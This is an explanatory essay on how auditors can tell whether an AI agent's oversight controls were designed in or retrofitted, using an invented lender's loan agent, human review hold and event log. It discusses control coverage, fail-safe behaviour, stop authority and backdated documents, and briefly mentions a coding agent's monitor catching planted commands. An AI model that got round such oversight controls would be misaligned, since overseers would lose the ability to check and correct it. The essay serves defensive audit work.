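An auditor can establish that the invented lender's hold worked from July to December without knowing when anyone first thought of it. To find out whether the lender designed the hold in or retrofitted it, the auditor needs different evidence, mostly about what people decided and wrote down before the agent was deployed.

The EU's AI Act, the GDPR, the medical software standard IEC 62304 and a study of avionics software for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) each cover part of how to tell whether a control was designed in or retrofitted, but none gives a single test. Organisations in other fields should check whether their own standards contain one. If not, auditors have to combine several kinds of evidence, and can borrow from the rules that medicine, aviation and data protection have developed for work done late.

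### Late work in medicine, aviation and data protection

In 2015 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) added rules for "legacy software" to its standard for medical devices. IEC's *Medical device software* (2015) defines this as software that a manufacturer legally put on the market and still sells, but without enough objective evidence that its development followed the current standard. The definition depends on what the manufacturer can prove now, so it covers software whose development records were lost as well as software that was never developed to the standard.

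Manufacturers of legacy software can comply in another way. They assess reports of incidents and near incidents, review the risks of continued use, and compare the documents they have with those the standard requires. For each missing document, they estimate how much risk they would remove by producing it and doing the work it documents. They must at least have test records for the whole software system. Finally, they record which version they are keeping in use and why.

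The lender could apply the same reasoning to its hold. Writing a proper specification now would be worthwhile because the lender would probably discover that the code ignores a score of 59.4. It would not protect any applicant to write up a design meeting that should have taken place in 2025.

In aviation, producing such documents late is called reverse engineering. Developers start from a detailed version of the software, usually its code, and work back to a more general one, such as the requirements. *Reverse Engineering* (Rierson) describes it as a way to produce documents that never existed, can't be found or are inadequate. The aircraft software standard DO-178B allows it. *Reverse Engineering for Software and Digital Systems* (Romanski, DeWalt and Daniels, 2016) studied the practice for the FAA, but isn't FAA policy. In its survey, 18% of the people who approve aviation software, only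 about nine people, said they rejected any project that used reverse engineering. Developers reported that approvers had initially rejected fewer than 5% of such projects.

Romanski and colleagues would accept reverse engineering if developers declare it in their plans, put the code under version control before writing requirements from it, and involve experts who know how the system should behave. The experts are essential because requirements written from code can accurately describe the wrong behaviour. A team that hides the practice risks losing approval when auditors discover it.

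They also suggest that developers should bear the burden of proof. If developers can't show that nobody worked backwards from the code, Romanski and colleagues would assume that somebody may have. An auditor of AI controls could adopt a similar rule and call a control designed in only if dated evidence supports it. If there is no such evidence, and nothing points to a later origin, the auditor would report "origin not established".

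Requirements written after the code can still be an independent check on it if the person writing them hasn't seen the code, because they aren't reverse engineered from it. At the lender, a loan officer who has never seen the hold's code could write down which refusals need to go to a person, and the engineers could compare the code with her answer.

EU data protection law can require organisations to add safeguards after a system is in use. Article 25 of the GDPR requires them to build in safeguards both when they decide how to process personal data and while they process it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, puts effectiveness "at the heart of the concept" in its *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020). Each measure should produce its intended result, and the organisation should be able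 to demonstrate this, for example with error rates or a fall in complaints. Organisations can consider cost when choosing measures, but cost doesn't excuse having none.

The AI Act exempts many older systems from its high-risk duties, but the EDPB expects organisations to review and update even systems designed before the GDPR. The lender's agent is much newer, so Article 25 of the GDPR already applied while the lender was designing it. If applicants' data needed a safeguard that the agent lacked in January, adding it in July would help the lender comply from then on but would not make the first six months compliant.

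### Seven criteria

The table combines criteria from several sources. The combination is a synthesis, not a published test.

| Criterion | Evidence | Auditor's check | Misleading sign | Based on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated requirements and design decisions | A risk assessment, a requirement and recorded choices from before launch | Compare the dates with those in the systems that stored the files | A ticket from 2025 that says "add logging later" | The AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke |
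| A trace from risk to requirement, build and test | Links between all four, with version numbers | Follow a risk forwards to its test, and a control back to its risk | A complete set of links that someone entered in one afternoon | IEC |
| Coverage of every route | A list of routes from the design stage, with the control on each | Compare the control's cases with an independent count | Full coverage of the cases in the log | Tallam |
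| The system can't act without the control | Actions that require something only the control can issue | Remove the control from a test copy and submit a case | The control has never been off | Koch |
| Behaviour on failure | A written decision to block or allow, with a test | Stop the control in a test copy | Actions that stop only because of an unrelated error | Tallam |
| Named authority to intervene | A named person with the power and the account permissions | Ask that person to stop a test copy | A job title in a policy | The AI Act and Gomez and colleagues |
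| Survival through updates | Tests of the control for every release | Match each release to its test results | The control's code hasn't changed | IEC and Gomez and colleagues |

Only the dates and the trace are direct evidence of a control's origin. Whether the control covers every route and blocks actions when it fails mainly indicates how good it is, because a careful team can achieve both in a retrofit and a careless team can miss both in the original design. Both should be easier to achieve when people plan the control and the system together, so an auditor who finds them missing has a clue that the control came late.

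### Dates and traces

Under Annex IV of the AI Act, the technical documentation for a high-risk system must record the key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. It must also include an assessment of the human oversight measures the system needs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. A provider that assesses its own system must verify that its design and development process is consistent with this documentation. The lender could not satisfy that check by describing a design process it never had, even if every control it described worked.

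These duties don't yet apply to the loan agent, but an auditor can still use them as a checklist. A 2025 ticket that said "add logging later" would not make the event log designed in. It would not make the log a planned later change either, because the ticket didn't specify which events to record and nobody assessed the idea before launch.

A trace links each document to the next. If the hold had been part of the lender's original design, the auditor might find a risk assessment from September 2025 that identified wrongful refusals in close cases. A requirement from October would refer to that risk, code from November would refer to the requirement, and a test from December would refer to both the requirement and the code version. IEC requires this link between requirements and tests. It also requires test records to state the expected and actual results, the software version, the set-up,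 the tools, the date and the person responsible. An auditor can check several of these details against other records.

Auditors should follow the trace in both directions. Working forwards from a risk can reveal that nobody built a control for it, but working back from a control is more likely to reveal a retrofit. At the lender, an auditor might trace the hold back to a meeting in May 2026 about complaints from self-employed applicants. Those complaints would be a good reason to add a control, but the meeting date would place the idea five months after launch.

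The links need reasons as well as reference numbers. Someone can enter "Risk 12" beside every test in a spreadsheet without considering whether the test addresses the risk. If Risk 12 concerns misread incomes, testing whether the hold catches a score of 58 doesn't address it, because the agent may give a misread application a score of 31.

### Coverage, dependence and failure

Tallam traces two of these criteria to Saltzer and Schroeder's classic list of security principles. Under "complete mediation", every access to every object is checked, and Tallam extends this to every step an agent takes. Under "fail-safe defaults", an action goes ahead only if the checks explicitly allow it.

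When a route bypasses a control, the auditor should find out which came first. The lender's overnight batch was already running when the engineers added the hold, so they overlooked the batch. If the batch had started in September, after the hold, the hold would have covered every route until then. A designed-in control can develop the same gap, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the hold was designed in or retrofitted.

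When the hold is removed from a test copy, the agent still refuses people, because the engineers inserted the hold into a path that already worked. A team designing the agent in 2025 could have made the loan database accept a refusal only with a one-time release code that only the hold could issue. The hold would issue the code immediately for clear refusals, and after a person's decision for borderline ones. With that design, every refusal in the overnight batch would have failed on the batch's first night, and somebody would have had to connect the batch to the hold.

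Release codes would not prove that the control was designed in, because the lender could still add them later. But to do so, it would have to change the database and every program that writes refusals to it while applicants were waiting for decisions. Koch gives a similar example of an agent that buys supplies. A rule limiting it to approved vendors is far easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools and limited credentials from the start. He warns that runtime filtering alone usually can't make an agent with overly broad access safe.

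When a control fails, the auditor should check what the system does and whether someone chose that behavior. If the system stops refusing requests when the rule engine crashes, the cause may be a deliberate setting or an unrelated error that the next update removes. A written decision from before launch, along with a test of the chosen behavior, would be evidence of design.

### Authority and updates

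Article 26(2) of the AI Act requires deployers to give overseers the necessary authority. Gomez and colleagues say auditors should examine escalation controls, override controls and release gates, where someone must approve a new version. None of these sources uses authority to tell whether a control was designed in or retrofitted. The date when authority was granted can still help, because access systems usually record when each account received a permission. If the head of lending's account received permission to stop the agent on 1 July 2026, a policy dated 2025 naming her as the overseer describes authority she did not yet have.

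Controls can also disappear or lose their purpose when the system changes. IEC requires manufacturers to retest medical software after changes, whatever its safety class. A team that designs in a control can add its tests to those it runs before every release, so that a release that drops the control fails them. The lender can do the same for a retrofitted control, but someone has to remember to add the tests. A control may stop working even if its code hasn't changed, so the team should also repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model.

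### How version histories expose backdated paperwork

Suppose a manager at the invented lender wants to describe the hold as designed in and gives the auditor a file of documents from 2025. The auditor compares them with records the manager doesn't control.

| Item | Date it carries | What other records show |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 10 November 2025 | The document system first stored the file on 3 August 2026 |
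| Requirement to hold refusals scoring 57 to 59 | 17 November 2025 | The lender chose this range after a trial in June 2026 |
| Approval by the head of risk | 24 November 2025 | He joined the lender in February 2026 |
| Test report | 12 December 2025 | It names a software version that engineers built on 24 June 2026 |

Each of these mismatches might have an innocent explanation. When an organisation moves to a new document system, every old file may get the same new storage date. Someone may also have corrected a typing error in August and saved the file under a new name. But a move to a new system doesn't explain why the requirement contains the result of a trial that had not yet happened. The auditor should ask for backups and emails from November 2025. If neither contains any trace of the documents, the only reasonable conclusion is that someone wrote them later.

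Program code is harder to backdate convincingly. Git, a widely used version control system, stores each change with a date from the engineer's computer, which the engineer can set to anything. But Git also identifies each change by a hash, a code calculated partly from the hash of the change before it, so inserting a change into November 2025 would alter every later hash. The old hashes may survive in build records, backups and other engineers' computers, and an auditor can compare them with the history the lender presents.

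A change with an old date can also appear after newer ones, which is suspicious but sometimes happens because engineers reorder their changes before merging them. Records of when the code first reached a shared server are better evidence than dates from an engineer's computer, especially if an outside company runs the server.

Approvals can give a document a date that its author doesn't control. An approval system that records who signed in, when, and which version they approved is much harder to fake than a name typed at the bottom of a page. Meeting invitations, minutes and budget requests can support the date. If one person approved 20 documents within ten minutes, the auditor should ask whether that person read them.

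The wording of a requirement can also show that someone wrote it from the code. Romanski and colleagues warn against requirements that merely restate code, because tests based on them check what the software does, not what it should do. At the lender, a requirement to hold "scores from 57 to 59" repeats the code's mistake about decimals. A test based on it would pass, even though an applicant with 59.4 would still be refused without review. A requirement to hold every refusal within three points of the pass mark would expose the fault.

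Writing documents late is not in itself dishonest. The lender could have dated its risk assessment 3 August 2026 and stated that it described a control already in use. The auditor would then have a useful document and no reason to doubt the lender's other evidence. Once a manager has supplied false dates, the auditor should recheck everything else that manager provided. The printer's count of letters would still be usable evidence, because it came directly from the printer.

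### The case that origin matters

The lender can fix a control it added late, but it can't recover the records the control would have made earlier or undo the harm it would have prevented. If the agent wrongly refused someone in March, that person may have lost a house or a business long before the lender added its hold.

Late controls also have to fit around choices that other people have already made. By July, the lender's staff and brokers depended on routes into the loan database that nobody had designed to allow for a hold. The EDPB warns that changing operations an organisation has already designed can be difficult and expensive. Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali (2026) make the same point in *The Moral Check*, using the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, institutions depend on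 the technology as it is, and changing it is expensive.

A requirement from before launch also gives auditors something independent to test against. Without one, the lender could define "borderline" as the cases the rule already holds, and the rule would cover every borderline case by definition. Even an honest team may struggle to imagine a different design after months of working with the existing one.

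Knowing whether a control was designed in or retrofitted is most useful when its performance is hard to measure, as with a stop function that nobody has had to use. Testing the function on a copy of the system can help, but the tests cover only the emergencies that the testers thought of. Evidence that the designers considered several kinds of failure and built the stop function to handle them therefore deserves more weight in such cases.

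### The case that only performance matters

If two lenders run identical rules with identical settings, their applicants get the same protection in October, even if one lender wrote its rule in 2025 and the other in 2026. The EDPB partly supports this view, because it judges measures by their results and doesn't prescribe particular ones. Romanski and colleagues likewise point out that the same checks can verify software whether developers wrote the requirements or the code first.

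Designed-in controls can also fail completely. Anthropic and OpenAI both planned to isolate tests from the internet, and in 2026 that isolation failed. An auditor who credited either company for the plan without checking whether the isolation worked would have missed the failure.

People who add a control later also know things that the original designers had to guess, such as which refusals lead to complaints. The Collingridge dilemma supports this side of the argument too, since a system's effects become clear only in use. IEC's route for legacy medical software, for example, requires manufacturers to consider actual incidents, which a product still in design can't have had.

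Focusing on a control's origin can also lead to bad decisions. If regulators or customers valued only designed-in controls, a company would have less reason to fix a fault after launch and more reason to backdate its paperwork. The lender was right to act in July, though it should have acted sooner.

This argument is convincing when someone is deciding whether to rely on a well-tested control now. It doesn't help an applicant whom the agent refused in March, and it is weaker for controls that have rarely had to act. An auditor should therefore give separate verdicts on a control's origin and its effectiveness. If the control was added late, the auditor should also look harder for forgotten routes, excessive permissions and updates that could remove it.

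### What comparisons can show

Direct comparisons of designed-in and retrofitted AI controls are hard to find, but the avionics study has some related figures. It covers 13 projects, with about 250,000 lines of code in total, at Verocel, a company that produces approval documents for aviation software. All 13 projects used reverse engineering and won approval.

| Serious errors per thousand lines | Reverse-engineered projects at Verocel | Military software developed in the usual order |
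|---|---|---|
| Found or expected during the work | 8 | 10 |
| Remaining after delivery | None reported | 1 |

The figures for military software come from a 1997 book by Capers Jones, a specialist in software quality. Taken at face value, they suggest that late documentation produces software at least as good as the usual method does, but two of the study's three authors worked for Verocel companies. The code also arrived complete and debugged, so its developers had removed many errors before Verocel began to count.

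The two columns may not define a serious error the same way either. Verocel put about half of its errors in its two most serious classes, while Romanski and colleagues counted 13% of Jones's totals as serious. At 13%, Verocel's figure would have been about two errors per thousand lines instead of eight. Even then, a lower number could mean cleaner code or a less thorough search.

Of 2,064 serious problems at Verocel, engineers found 1,108 (54%) through manual analysis, mostly while writing more general descriptions of the software from detailed ones. The original developers had already tested the software informally. Careful work on late requirements can therefore find real faults, which is a good reason for the lender to write a specification for its hold now. However, the projects added documents and tests to existing software, so they don't show how well a control works when someone adds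 it late.

In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic check that the company added later to its coding agent stopped far more planted commands than the human testers did. But this compares software with people, and an automatic check might have done just as well if Anthropic had designed it in from the start.

A fair comparison would give two teams similar systems and the same knowledge, and vary only the stage at which they add the control. The lender could come close to this when it replaces its model in 2028. One team could adapt the existing hold while another designed a new one from the risk assessment, without seeing the old code. Both would have the same records of past mistakes, and the lender could test both holds on the same planted errors before the new model went into service. One trial would not settle the general question, but it would help the lender choose between the two holds.

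### Verdicts on the loan agent

The hypothetical lender's auditor now has enough evidence to judge all three controls for the second half of 2026. Suppose staff tested the statement of reasons by rerunning a random sample of 100 refusals with one or more facts changed, and found the stated reason wrong in 30.

| Control | Origin | Evidence of origin | Effectiveness, July to December 2026 | Evidence of effectiveness |
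|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event log | Retrofitted | Nobody specified the events before launch, and the first code dates from June 2026 | Effective, except for the overnight batch | The log contained 99% of October's decisions, by the printer's count |
| Hold on borderline refusals | Retrofitted | The idea came from complaints in 2026, and the documents from 2025 are false | Effective for its stated purpose, except for the overnight batch | A person decided 6,000 of 6,240 refusals that scored 57 to 59 |
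| Statement of reasons | Retrofitted | The first template dates from May 2026 | Ineffective | The reason was wrong in 30 of 100 sampled letters |

The three controls have the same origin but perform very differently, so the auditor could not have predicted from their dates how well they would work. The log is good evidence about nearly every decision it was meant to record. An investigator can rely on it for a September application after checking that the application didn't go through the overnight batch.

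The verdict on the hold depends on its purpose. The hold ensures that a person decides most refusals within a narrow range of scores. If the lender claimed that it protected applicants from wrongful refusals in general, the verdict would be much worse. In the earlier example, reviewers correct only 28 of about 230 wrongful refusals a month, because most never reach them.

The statement of reasons fails even though every refused applicant receives one. If the sample is typical, about 6,000 letters a month give a false reason. Adding the letters late may be part of the cause. If the lender had planned them in 2025, it could have had ordinary software decide whether an applicant could afford the loan and supply the reason. But a careless team could also have designed in a model that wrote plausible false reasons from the first day.

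The lender should stop sending reasons it can't support and have a person check disputed cases first. It should also connect the overnight batch to the log and the hold. These repairs could improve the 2027 verdicts on effectiveness, but the controls in the 2026 version would still be retrofitted.

The hold could receive a different verdict on origin in the new version planned for 2028. It will be designed in for that version if the lender specifies it in response to an identified risk, then builds and tests it with the new model before the version goes into service. This applies even if much of the hold's code dates from June 2026. An auditor's verdict on origin should therefore name the version it covers.
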